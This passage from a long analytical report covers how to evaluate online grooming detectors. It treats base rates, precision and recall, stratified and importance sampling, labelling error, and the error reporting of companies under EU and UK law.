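| Vogt and colleagues, BERT-base | segments | 10.84% | 82% | 27% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Chehbouni and colleagues, 1% false-positive rate | segments | 10.84% | 88% | 38% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| An and colleagues, best by chat | chats | 0.585% | 63% | 75% | 23% | 2.8% |
| Peersman and colleagues, competition test | users | 0.116% | 89% | 99% | 88% | 42% |

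The rows count different things, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. Prevalence on the same platform also differs by unit, so the column that applies depends on what the row counts. The detector in the bottom row loses the least precision as prevalence falls because it wrongly flags so few users, though it found only 60% of the predators.

The second row also shows that converting from precision is safer than converting from a rounded false-positive rate. Chehbouni and colleagues report the rate as 0.01, but a precision of 0.88 on PANC implies about 1.4%. Using exactly 1% would give a precision of 7.7% at a prevalence of 0.1%, a third higher than the 5.7% in the table.

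### When the conversion fails

The conversion is valid only if the positives and negatives on the platform resemble those in the test and differ only in their proportions. Random downsampling, as in the SCoRL test, meets this condition, but filtering doesn't. For example, PANC excludes group chats and exchanges of fewer than six messages, and a detector's false-positive rate on those could be quite different.

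Medical tests have long had this problem. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes how a test developed on hospital patients with a suspected disease typically has a lower recall and a lower false-positive rate when family doctors use it to screen the general population. Both rates change because the test is used on a different group of people. Referred patients tend to have symptoms even if they turn out to be healthy, which makes them easier to mistake for ill.

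Non-predatory chats are similarly varied. Prosser and Edwards (2024), in *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, gave six language models of the time eight real conversations that involved no grooming and asked whether one participant was at risk of it. They scored each answer from +2, for correctly finding no risk and giving good reasons, to −2, for definitely finding grooming and giving harmful reasoning, and averaged the scores over ten runs.

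On the question about the first participant, Meta's LLaMA 2 scored a perfect 2 on two ordinary conversations between adults and −1.8 on two conversations between teenagers that had sexual content. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 2 on one of the adult conversations and −2 on both teenage ones. These results show that a single false-positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of harmless chat, although two conversations of each kind are too few to estimate error rates, and newer models may do better.

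Precision also depends on the mix of innocent chats. In an invented example, a detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyday chats and 20% of intimate chats between consenting people. If 1% of innocent chats are intimate, its overall false-positive rate is 0.3%, and at a prevalence of 0.1% its precision is 23%. If 5% of innocent chats are intimate, with the same detector and prevalence, the false-positive rate is 1.1% and precision falls to 8%.

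The non-predatory chats in PAN12 and PANC leave out some of the hardest cases. Chehbouni and colleagues note that they lack conversations among family, friends or partners, and Vogt and colleagues warn that this gap could cause false alarms. The language also dates from 2012 or earlier and contains no emojis.

These gaps could make the real false-positive rate higher than the published one, while a platform full of short exchanges about games could have a lower rate. An evaluator can measure the false-positive rate for each kind of chat, weight the rates by the platform's mix of chats, and use the result in Bayes' rule.

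## Building a test set and estimating error rates from few cases

An evaluator with access to a platform's chats can sample them, have people label the sample and count the detector's errors. This measures recall and the false-positive rate on that platform, so the evaluator doesn't have to convert figures from someone else's test. Because grooming is so rare, how useful these counts are depends largely on how the evaluator samples the chats.

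### The unit, the traffic and the split

The test should count whatever an alert leads someone to act on, so if an alert opens a case about a user, it should count users. The choice of unit can change the measured prevalence. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI (2025) estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users.

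The sample should come from all the chats the detector will score, including the group chats, short exchanges and languages that public data sets leave out. Kaushik and Hasan could record only public game chat. Their software recovered about 92% of the messages when checked against a hand transcription. Vogt and colleagues think grooming is very rare in group chats because predators depend on going unnoticed, so error rates from public chat may not hold for private messages.

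Companies also build test sets from cases chosen to be difficult. OpenAI does this for conversations about mental health, and warns that error rates on these sets do not represent ordinary traffic. Such a set can show whether a new version of a detector fixes the old one's weaknesses, but evaluators should report its results separately from those on ordinary traffic.

If the evaluator also trains the detector, all of a user's chats have to go in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the detector can learn one person's nickname, spelling or favourite phrases in training and recognise them in the test. The most active predator in PAN12's training part appears in 182 conversations. A random 70:30 split would put about 127 of them in training and 55 in the test, and the detector's score would then include finding someone from its own training data.

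Vogt and colleagues split PANC by complete chat, so all the segments of a predator chat are in the same part of the split. In *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation*, Cook, Zilka and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise eleven communication strategies in predators' messages. They split 6,771 messages from only 24 chats into training, test and validation parts, and do not mention keeping each offender's messages in a single part. Most of the offenders in the test part probably also wrote messages in the training part, so the scores may not hold for a new offender.

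Splitting the data by user is difficult because every chat has at least two participants. The evaluator has to keep people who chatted with one another on the same side of the split, or drop the chats that cross it. Training on older chats and testing on newer ones is closer to real use, as long as the test set leaves out users from the earlier period.

### Why a random sample finds almost nothing

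To measure recall, the evaluator has to look for grooming among the chats that the detector did not flag. Suppose 500 positives hide among 10 million unflagged chats. A random sample of 10,000 will contain, on average, half of one:

10,000 × 500 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.5

About 61% of such samples would contain no predatory chats, and the evaluator might conclude that the detector missed nothing. Another 30% would contain exactly one, which would lead to an estimate of 1,000 missed chats, twice the true number.

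Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of labels needed to estimate recall grows in proportion to 1 ÷ prevalence. For a 95% interval that extends a margin w on either side of the estimate, their result becomes

labels needed ≈ 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ (w² × prevalence)

Estimating a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 positives. A random sample needs about 25,000 labeled messages to contain that many at a prevalence of 1%, 246,000 at 0.1% and 2.5 million at 0.01%. For a given accuracy, the number of labels needed to estimate it doesn't depend on prevalence, and 380 are enough to measure an accuracy of 99% to within one point. A small random sample can therefore give a precise estimate of accuracy and almost no information about recall.

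### Sampling by score

The usual remedy is to label more of the chats that are likely to be positive and then correct for having done so. In stratified sampling, the evaluator sorts chats into bands (strata) by the detector's score and samples each band at its own rate. Every labelled chat then gets a weight:

weight = chats in the band ÷ chats labelled in the band

A chat with a weight of 100 represents 100 chats. In the hypothetical example below, a detector has flagged 10,000 chats and left 10 million unflagged, and the evaluator can again label 10,000 chats.

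| Score band | Chats | Labelled | Weight | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 4,000 | 12.5 | 32 | 400 |
| Middle | 300,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Low | 9,650,000 | 1,000 | 9,650 | 0 | 0 |

recall = 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 400 + 100 + 0) = 80%

Without the weights, recall would come out as 400 ÷ 433, or 92%. That is too high because the evaluator labelled a fifth of the flagged chats but only 8% of those just below the threshold and 1% of the middle band. The weighted results also reflect the real prevalence of 2,500 ÷ 10,010,000, or 0.025%.

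*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulates this method for a classifier that detects something rare, with a true recall of 0.950. Labelling 60 items from each of ten score bands gave an average estimate of 0.951 with a spread of 0.014, while random sampling gave 0.952 with a spread of 0.034. Both were close on average, but an evaluator usually draws only one sample, and a single random sample was more likely to be far off.

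### The chats with the lowest scores

The worked example is weakest in its bottom row, because the band may contain positives even though the 1,000 chats included none. If a share p of the band is positive, the chance of finding none among n labelled chats is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. An evaluator who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three.

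With 1,000 labels, the upper limit on the positive rate in the low band is 0.3%, or 28,950 of its 9,650,000 chats. If the band held that many positives, recall would be 6%, not 80%. To lower the limit to 100 positives, the evaluator would have to label about 290,000 low-scoring chats and find no positives.

Few teams can do that, so most estimates of recall assume that the low band is nearly empty. Evaluators can test this assumption against user reports and police cases, because a confirmed grooming chat with a low score shows that it is wrong. These sources can't establish how many grooming chats the band contains, since many harms go unreported. Evaluators can also add a second detector of a different design and place a chat in the low band only if both detectors score it low.

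### Giving each chat its own chance of selection

Importance sampling gives each chat its own chance of selection, usually based on its score, instead of grouping chats into bands. A chat's weight is the chance it would have had in a plain random draw divided by the chance it actually had, so a chat that was ten times as likely to enter the sample gets a weight of one tenth. The recall estimate is the total weight of the flagged positives divided by the total weight of all positives.

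In Marchant and Rubinstein's version, the program uses each new batch of labels to re-estimate which items would be most informative to label next, and adjusts each item's chance of selection. They tested it on seven data sets, repeating each test 1,000 times. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest or joint lowest error in estimating F1 on six of the seven.

One data set contained about 54,000 pairs of product listings, with one true match for every 1,075 non-matches. On it, random sampling had at least ten times the squared error of the importance-sampling methods. Stratified sampling did about as badly, probably because the version tested sampled each band in proportion to its size and so hardly oversampled the matches.

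Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined the two methods at Amazon. They gave each band labels in proportion to its size and used importance sampling inside the bands. On a breast-cancer data set with 50 labels, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while random sampling's squared error was 1.65 times the combination's. On handwritten digits with 80 labels, importance sampling alone did better than the combination. Random sampling's squared error was 3.4 times that of importance sampling alone and 2.2 times that of the combination.

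Marsigli and Lopez de Haro were estimating a classifier's overall error rate, for which proportional bands make sense. Proportional bands would be a poor choice for estimating recall on grooming, because the flagged band in the worked example would receive about 10 of the 10,000 labels.

Pinterest uses a similar method every day to estimate the prevalence of rare violations of its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views times its risk score, plus a small constant so that every item can be selected. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Evaluators can also use the same sample to estimate recall by checking which of the violations a detector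 had flagged.

Relying too heavily on the score backfires. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues narrowed the confidence interval by 46% when they multiplied views by the score. When they used the fourth power of the score, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself, because a few low-scoring items with huge weights dominated the result. They watch for this with Kish's effective sample size:

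effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For the worked example this comes to about 1,080, although the evaluator labelled 10,000 chats. The low band's weights of 9,650 cause most of the reduction. Dobi and colleagues also track the number of positives in the sample, because that number limits precision most when violations are rare.

### Intervals for small counts

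Even a well-drawn test may contain few positives, so every recall figure needs an interval. The test of SCoRL described earlier used 69 complete predator chats. A detector that finds 68 of 69 has a measured recall of 98.6%, with a 95% interval of about 92% to 99.7%. This is the Wilson interval:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the share found, n is the number of positives and z is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), would give a range of 95.7% to 101.4%, but recall can't exceed 100%. By the rule of three, a detector that found all 69 could still miss up to 4.3% of such chats, so this test can't show that it is better than one that found 68.

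A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 innocent chats may still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%. At a prevalence of 0.01% and a recall of 90%, its precision would then be 3%. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 innocent chats with no false alarms.

These formulas assume that the items are independent, but segments of the same chat are not. The 1,426 positive segments in PANC's test set come from only 199 predator chats. If the segments were independent, the 95% interval for the BERT-base detector's recall of 0.96 would run from about 95% to 97%. If the detector always found or missed all the segments of a chat together, the test would amount to 199 cases and the interval would run from 92% to 98%.

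The bootstrap handles this better. A program draws offenders at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has drawn as many as the set contains. It then calculates recall from all of their segments. The program repeats both steps at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the recall values forms the interval. Vogt and colleagues reported their recall with ±0.01, but that figure is the variation across three training runs and does not replace this interval.

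### Who labels the chats

Cook and colleagues needed over 600 hours to label their 6,771 predator messages, more than five minutes for each. Two of the researchers, both trained in forensic psychology, did the labeling and had time to check their agreement only on a sample. Cook and colleagues describe the eleven strategies as so subtle that experts frequently disagree. OpenAI found 71% to 77% agreement among clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable.

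Percentage agreement, like accuracy, is misleading for rare labels. Two reviewers who each pick 1% of chats at random and call them grooming will agree on 98% of chats, although their kappa is zero. It is more informative to report kappa and, among chats that at least one reviewer labelled positive, the share that both labelled positive. The evaluator can also calculate recall twice, counting disputed chats as positive and then as negative, to show how far the result depends on them.

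Language models make it practical to label much larger samples. Pinterest uses one to label more than a million items a day, after comparing its labels with the majority vote of three people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that fewer than one in 1,000 showed severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality.

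A sample that large nearly removes the problem of chance but not the problem of labelling errors. Dobi and colleagues express the effect as

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

where r is the labeller's recall and f its false-positive rate. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, and about half the items labelled positive are in fact negative. At a true prevalence of 0.01%, about 11 in 12 would be.

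The Rogan–Gladen correction, a method from medical screening, reverses the formula:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f) = (0.0019 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%

The correction works only if the evaluator knows f accurately, and the rule of three shows how many human-checked negatives that takes.

Labelling errors distort estimates most where the weights are large. In the low band of the worked example, wrongly labelling one innocent chat as grooming would add 9,650 nonexistent misses and cut the estimated recall from 80% to 16%. With an f of 0.1%, the 1,000 labels in that band would produce one such error on average. Experts should therefore recheck every positive that has a large weight, as Pinterest's experts do when a result looks suspicious.

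### Checking only what the detector flagged

Many teams save effort by reviewing only flagged items, which measures precision but doesn't count the misses. In the Roblox study, the language model flagged 7,254 of the 38,856 blocks of chat, and the researchers reviewed only flagged blocks. They acknowledge that the model will have missed some unsafe chat.

In the team's random sample of labelled blocks, the model passed about 1,325 as safe, and 82 of those (6%) were unsafe. At that rate, the 31,602 blocks it did not flag in the full set would include about 2,000 unsafe ones. This is a rough estimate, and the real number may be higher because the team may have used a stricter cut-off for flagging blocks in the full run. The model flagged a third of the labelled sample but less than a fifth of the full set.

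Cook and colleagues had the same problem when an expert checked their model's suggestions. Together, the expert and model came close to manual labelling in precision but not in recall, because the expert never saw messages that the model had not suggested. A test set is also biased if all its positives come from an older detector's alerts. A new detector's recall on that set is only the share of the older detector's true positives that it also flags, so grooming that only the new detector catches does not count.

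### What decoy chats leave out

Researchers without access to a platform's data have to use public datasets such as PAN12, where the positives are conversations with adult decoys. Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, argue that the adult volunteers probably answered differently from children, which may have changed how the offenders wrote. The volunteers also couldn't agree to requests for pictures or video. Offenders who wanted these soon moved on, so the data contain hardly any of their conversations. High recall on PAN12 is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch such offenders.

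Chats with real victims are hard to obtain. In 2021, Vogt and colleagues knew of only one detection study that had used them. Its logs came from the children's game MovieStarPlanet and are not public.

Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, compared chats that offenders had with real victims, with decoys and with police officers. They trained a model on each group to predict how many grooming strategies human readers had seen in a three-message passage. On the highest-risk passages, the mean squared error was 9.1 for victims, 7.8 for decoys and 6.6 for police. Many of the passages that the models scored too low contained no explicit language. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) reports that the three groups differ in how much indirect language they contain, and that model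 performance varies with it.

These results suggest that severe passages are harder to recognise in real victims' chats. Averaged over all passages, though, the errors were similar, at 3.4 for victims, 3.2 for decoys and 3.6 for police. Bihani and colleagues trained and tested within each group, so the results do not show how much worse a detector trained on decoy chats performs on real ones.

The gaps in the public data affect different measures:

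| Gap in PAN12 and PANC | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|
| Adult decoys in place of children | Recall |
| Few offenders who wanted pictures or video quickly | Recall for this kind of offender |
| Language from 2012 or earlier | Recall and false-positive rate |
| Innocent chats only as short segments | False-positive rate over a long chat |
| Few intimate chats between people who know each other | False-positive rate |
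| Predatory and innocent chats from different websites | Recall and false-positive rate |

If all the predatory chats come from one source and the innocent ones from others, a classifier can score well by learning each website's habits or formatting. Lykousas and Patsakis note that the organisers of PAN12 did not remove such cues, which may have inflated the competition's scores. Testing on held-out PAN12 data won't expose this problem because those data contain the same cues.

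### Testing on another data set

Testing a detector on data from a different source can show whether it generalizes. *Enhanced Online Grooming Detection Employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis* (2024) trained classifiers on Perverted Justice chats to tell adults' messages from children's, treating the decoys as the children. It then tested the classifiers on held-out Perverted Justice chats and on PAN12.

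RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, labelled 83% to 89% of messages correctly on the Perverted Justice chats, depending on how many uncertain messages the researchers left out. On PAN12 it labelled only 65% to 67% correctly. About 68% of the PAN12 messages in this test came from predators, so a rule that called every message "adult" would have done about as well.

The researchers then combined the message labels for each person and flagged a chat if one participant appeared to be an adult and the other a child. The best version of this system found 1,107 of the 1,172 predatory chats in PAN12 and wrongly flagged 27 of the 10,336 others. Its recall was 94%, its precision 98% and its F1 0.96. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, found only 717 predatory chats with the same settings.

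But the two data sets overlap. PAN12 contains 80% of an earlier version of the Perverted Justice collection, and the researchers trained on the full collection and did not report removing the shared chats. RoBERTa had therefore probably seen many of the predatory test chats in training, and the F1 of 0.96 may overstate how well it detects new offenders. The overlap also makes the poor message-level result puzzling, since a model should do better on chats it has already seen. The researchers doubted that predators had written 68% of the messages, so faulty labels may explain part of the drop.

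A stricter experiment would remove every shared chat and offender before training, and take innocent chats from a third source. Its precision would still have to be converted to the platform's prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the 98% precision from this test would become 27%.

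## What false alarms and misses cost in safety and legal settings

At a precision of 27%, nearly three alerts in four are wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the alerts trigger. A moderator can close a mistaken case in minutes, but a mistaken police report can lead to a search of an innocent person's home. The table lists the consequences from mildest to most severe.

| What the alert leads to | Who bears a false alarm | Who bears a miss | Does a person check first? |
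|---|---|---|---|
| A warning to a child or parent | The child, and the friend or relative under suspicion | The child, who gets no warning | Usually not |
| A place in a moderator's queue | The people whose chat a stranger reads, and children whose cases wait longer | The child, whose chat nobody reviews | The moderator is the check |
| An account ban | The user, who loses contacts and messages | The child, and others the offender can still reach | Depends on the service |
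| A report to a clearing house or the police | The user, who may face an investigation | The child, and later victims | Yes for grooming, under EU law |
| Evidence in court | The defendant | The child, and later victims | Judge or jury |

### Warnings to children and parents

A warning to a child helps only during the conversation, so there is rarely time for a person to check it first. One mistaken warning does little harm, but a service may send many. Suppose one chat in 10,000 is predatory and the detector has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. About 11 of every 12 warnings would be wrong, and children who mostly see mistaken warnings have good reason to dismiss a real one.

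An alert to a parent can do more harm, because it reveals that the child is having a private conversation and perhaps what it is about. Some of those conversations are requests for help. The preamble to the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which currently allows messaging services to scan chats for abuse, describes confidentiality as necessary for victims to communicate safely with a trusted adult. A detector that mistakes such a chat for grooming could reveal it to the person the child was trying to get away from.

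### Moderators' queues

Very few companies publish error figures for detecting grooming in text. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers 2023 and 2024 data from five companies that scanned messages under an earlier version of the law, Regulation (EU) 2021/1232: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo. Only Yubo, a social app for meeting new people, reported detecting grooming. Its moderators took no action on 20% of the cases flagged as grooming in 2023 and 13% in 2024, which implies a precision of about 80% and 87%.

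The Commission calls Yubo's 87% an "accuracy rate" but explains it as 87 confirmed cases out of every 100 flagged, which is precision. In the next sentence, it cites a research review in which machine-learning methods reached 92% accuracy in the usual sense. The two figures can't be compared, though a reader could easily conclude from them that the research systems are better than Yubo's. At any prevalence below 8%, a rule that flags nothing would have an accuracy above 92%.

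The same confusion arose in 2022, when the Commission proposed a permanent scanning law and cited a Microsoft figure of 88% accuracy for a grooming detector. That figure, too, meant that reviewers would dismiss 12 of every 100 flagged conversations. In reply, the EU's two data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, warned in their joint opinion *Avis conjoint 4/2022* (2022) that detection tools could perform much worse in real use than expected and produce a higher share of false positives. They also wanted performance figures for the specific context of use, and pointed out that tools can be biased against groups poorly represented in the training data.

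Yubo's 87% is the best published evidence that most of a live text detector's flags can be correct, but it has three weaknesses. Yubo didn't report recall, and a company can reach high precision by flagging only the most blatant chats. The figure is measured against moderators' decisions, so it doesn't account for their mistakes. According to one column of the Commission's table, the error ratio covers grooming cases, but according to another, the data also cover newly detected abuse images, so the precision for text alone may be different.

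Yubo counted 3,742 cases of solicitation in the EU in 2024. If all of them began as automatic flags, then at 87% precision there would have been about 4,300 flags, of which moderators would have dismissed about 560. That is about 12 flags a day, few enough for a person to read each one carefully.

### Account bans

Human review makes a ban safer, but how much safer depends on the precision of the flags that reach the reviewer. In this invented example, each queue has 10,000 flags, and reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 2% of the innocent ones.

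| Precision of the flags | Real cases confirmed | Innocent users confirmed | Share of bans that are wrong | Real cases dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 7,830 | 26 | 0.3% | 870 |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 30% | 50 |

When equally careful reviewers work from the queue with less precise flags, the share of their bans that are wrongful is about a hundred times higher, because they review many more innocent people. Saying that "a human reviews every case" is therefore no substitute for reporting the precision of the flags.

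Appeals also provide some evidence of wrongful bans. Yubo suspended 7,720 EU accounts in 2023, 6,780 of them for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child. It received 1,159 complaints and restored about 50 accounts. In 2024 it received 31 complaints and restored none. Complaints fell far more steeply than cases, which numbered 4,484 that year. The European Commission says it could draw no conclusions from such variation because the companies did not explain what the appeals covered or why they had reversed decisions. Few reinstatements can mean that a company made few mistakes, or that few people found or trusted its appeals process.

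The best-known wrongful ban involved images. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler son for a doctor at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the photos, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account, which held his email, contacts and family photos.

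### Error figures for images

Most published error rates are for image detection, and they are almost no help in estimating the error rates of text detectors. Services find known abuse images by computing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image and comparing it with the hashes of images that analysts have already confirmed as abuse. Every grooming conversation is new, so text detectors can't use this method and have to judge by patterns. Classifiers that look for new abuse images face the same difficulty.

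The companies calculated their error rates in different ways, as the table shows.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | How the company calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Image matches that reviewers rejected ÷ all items flagged |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored ÷ items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account actions reversed ÷ appeals |
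| Microsoft | None | None | Said it had too little data |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action |

Google's ratio is 1 − precision, as judged by its reviewers. Meta's ratio counts only the mistakes that a user appealed and Meta then acknowledged. Meta restored 4.6% of the items that users appealed in 2023, fourteen times its published error rate. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the real share of mistakes probably lies between 4.6% and the published rate. LinkedIn reported a ratio of 0%, but its numerator and denominator were both zero, so the ratio is undefined.

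The Commission also quotes an estimate that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's image-matching tool, makes at most one false match in 50 billion. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024, so at that rate it would expect no false matches in most years. Google's reviewers rejected about one match in 100 or 200. Google uses other tools too, but the figures differ mainly because the PhotoDNA estimate is a share of everything scanned, while Google's ratio is a share of what it flagged. Even when the software works correctly, it can flag an innocent image that was wrongly added to the list of confirmed abuse images. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn all reported having analysts check the hashes or the items behind them.

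For new images, the Commission cites a classifier from Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, that can run at "a 99% precision rate". The Commission says this means a 0.1% false-positive rate, but both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the images are abusive. Microsoft identified abuse in about 26,000 of the items it scanned in 2024, or 0.00027%. On the same traffic, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about 9.6 million false alarms, and its precision would be around 0.3%.

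### Reports to the police

When a company reports a user, a false alarm affects people outside the company. Most reports about European users go first to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, which forwards them to national police forces. NCMEC received 7,691 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2022, 32,303 in 2023 and 106,069 in 2024. Part of the 2024 rise is probably due to a US law from that year requiring companies to report the online enticement of children. The national statistics that the European Commission collected don't include the share of grooming reports that proved to be criminal.

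Many reports turn out not to be relevant under criminal law, according to German figures that cover all reports together, most of which concern images. The German interior ministry, federal criminal police and abuse commissioner state that Germany received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). For 2023, a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, gives 89,336 relevant reports, about half of the 180,287 that Germany told the Commission it had received.

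The detectors may still have been right about some of the other half, since reported material can break a company's rules, or American law, without being a crime in Germany. The campaign group European Digital Rights lists two typical cases in *Fact checking of top 9 claims on CSA Regulation* (2023): photos of naked children on a beach, and sexual messages that teenagers send each other willingly. The distinction hardly matters to the person under suspicion, because the police have a file on someone who has committed no crime whether or not the detector was mistaken.

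The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2022 that of 4,192 NCMEC referrals to the Irish police in 2020, officers had confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and found that 471 (11%) were not. Campaigners can quote 20% as the share that was real, and supporters 11% as the share that was false, but neither figure is the precision because more than two thirds of the referrals are in neither category.

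Police also have limited time to handle reports. Denmark received 7,556 reports in 2022 and opened 2,474 cases. In 2024 it received 10,918 and opened 2,097, so reports rose by 44% while cases fell by 15%. In 2023 Sweden ran a national operation to work through NCMEC reports that it had not prioritised, some of them from 2018. If some of those reports were about a child in danger, the delay had in practice turned a correct alert into a miss. Large numbers of weak reports make such delays more likely.

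### Why a flag is a reason to look and not proof

A precision of 8%, as in the warnings example, can be good enough for a reviewer, who will find about one real case in every 12 flags and can close the rest. Punishing everyone flagged would mean punishing about 11 innocent people for each offender.

The same detector wrongly flags one innocent chat in 1,000, but because predatory chats are so rare, a flag alone leaves a probability of guilt of about 8%. A juror who heard only the false-positive rate might conclude that a flagged defendant is 99.9% likely to be guilty. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of a flag given innocence with the chance of innocence given a flag.

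Other evidence can raise the probability quickly. A probability of 8% means odds of about 1 to 11. Suppose investigators then learn that a man of 40 had told a 12-year-old he was 13, and suppose this is 200 times as likely to be true of a groomer as of an innocent person. The odds become about 18 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%.

This works only if the new evidence is independent of the flag. A moderator who reads the passage that set off the detector may be misled by the same words, especially if told that the software flagged them. The user's real age, the child's own account and messages that the detector never scored are better evidence. A court can read the flagged messages itself. The score is computed from those messages, so it adds little and shouldn't replace them.

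Public statistics can't show how often a flag leads to a conviction. The European Commission found no way to link convictions to companies' reports. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that all the convictions they counted came from cases that began with NCMEC reports. Sweden counted 123 such convictions in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. It received between 16,800 and 23,834 reports a year, but several reports can concern one user, and courts may decide a case years after the report.

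### Misses and the lawsuits over them

Misses are harder to document than false alarms because a banned user can appeal, but nobody gets a notice when a detector overlooks a chat. The Roblox study described earlier is one of the few that counted the conversations a company's filter had let through, and only some of those involved suspected grooming.

Lawsuits bring other misses to light. In September 2025 a mother sued Roblox and the chat service Discord over the death of her 15-year-old son, alleging that a man who posed as a child had groomed him on Roblox and continued on Discord. Louisiana's attorney general had sued Roblox a month earlier, alleging that it failed to protect children from predators. Roblox rejected the claims. Even if these allegations were proven, they would not show whether a detector scored the chat too low, a moderator dismissed the alert, or no detector scanned the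 messages. An evaluator with access to the logs should separate these cases, because a better detector would fix only the first.

Grooming that happens where no software looks is a miss too, although no test of the detector will count it. Reports about EU users from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1.02 million in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of the drop to services that adopted end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages, and stopped scanning. The recall that matters for children is therefore

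recall across the service = share of grooming in scanned chats × the detector's recall

A detector with 80% recall finds 40% of the grooming on a service where half of it takes place in encrypted chats.

### What the law asks of accuracy

Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 expired on 3 April 2026, after the EU's institutions failed to agree on an extension. Its replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, dates from July 2026 and applies until 3 April 2028. It allows but does not require services to scan messages for abuse images and grooming, and it excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted chats.

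The replacement law requires technology that is "sufficiently reliable", meaning that it must "limit to the maximum extent possible the rate of errors". It doesn't set a maximum rate or name a metric. Companies must publish "the numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)", but the law doesn't specify what to divide by. The old law didn't either, so Google, Meta and LinkedIn used three different denominators. Companies don't have to report misses, so one whose detector flagged nothing would have no errors to report.

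A standard reporting form could fix part of this. The Commission has to draw one up within three months of the law's entry into force, and companies' first reports are due after six months. The old law also had a form, but the Commission adopted it only in November 2024, and none of the five companies used it for that year's report. If the new form required companies to report the numbers of flagged, confirmed and scanned items, separately for text and images, readers could calculate precision and make a reasonable estimate of the false-positive rate. Measuring recall would also require a labelled sample of chats that the detector had not flagged.

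For grooming, the European Parliament and Council of the EU also limit which detectors a service can use. The software may rely only on relevant key indicators and objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. It may detect patterns in text but must not be able to work out the substance of the conversation. A language model that reads a chat and explains why it looks like grooming, as the models in the Roblox study did, would be hard to reconcile with these conditions.

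The service must also have a person confirm suspected grooming before reporting it to the police or a clearing house. The rules for banning an account are less strict. They require human oversight, human intervention "where necessary" and a way for the user to complain, and users can also go to court. EU law therefore protects users more against a mistaken police report than against a mistaken ban. This matches the severity of the two errors, although losing an account can also be serious.

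Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse content. To be accredited, the technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy that the government approves on Ofcom's advice. The Act leaves the choice of accuracy measure to those standards. When Ofcom considers recommending detection software in its codes of practice, it must take account of the software's accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias. The codes can't recommend software that analyses private messages, where much grooming takes place.

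Ofcom's first code on illegal content, from December 2024, comes closer to a usable test. Under it, services that match images by similarity should configure the software to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall. This covers both false alarms and misses, but the code sets no minimum for either measure, and the passage concerns images, not chat messages.

### The case for scanning and the case against it

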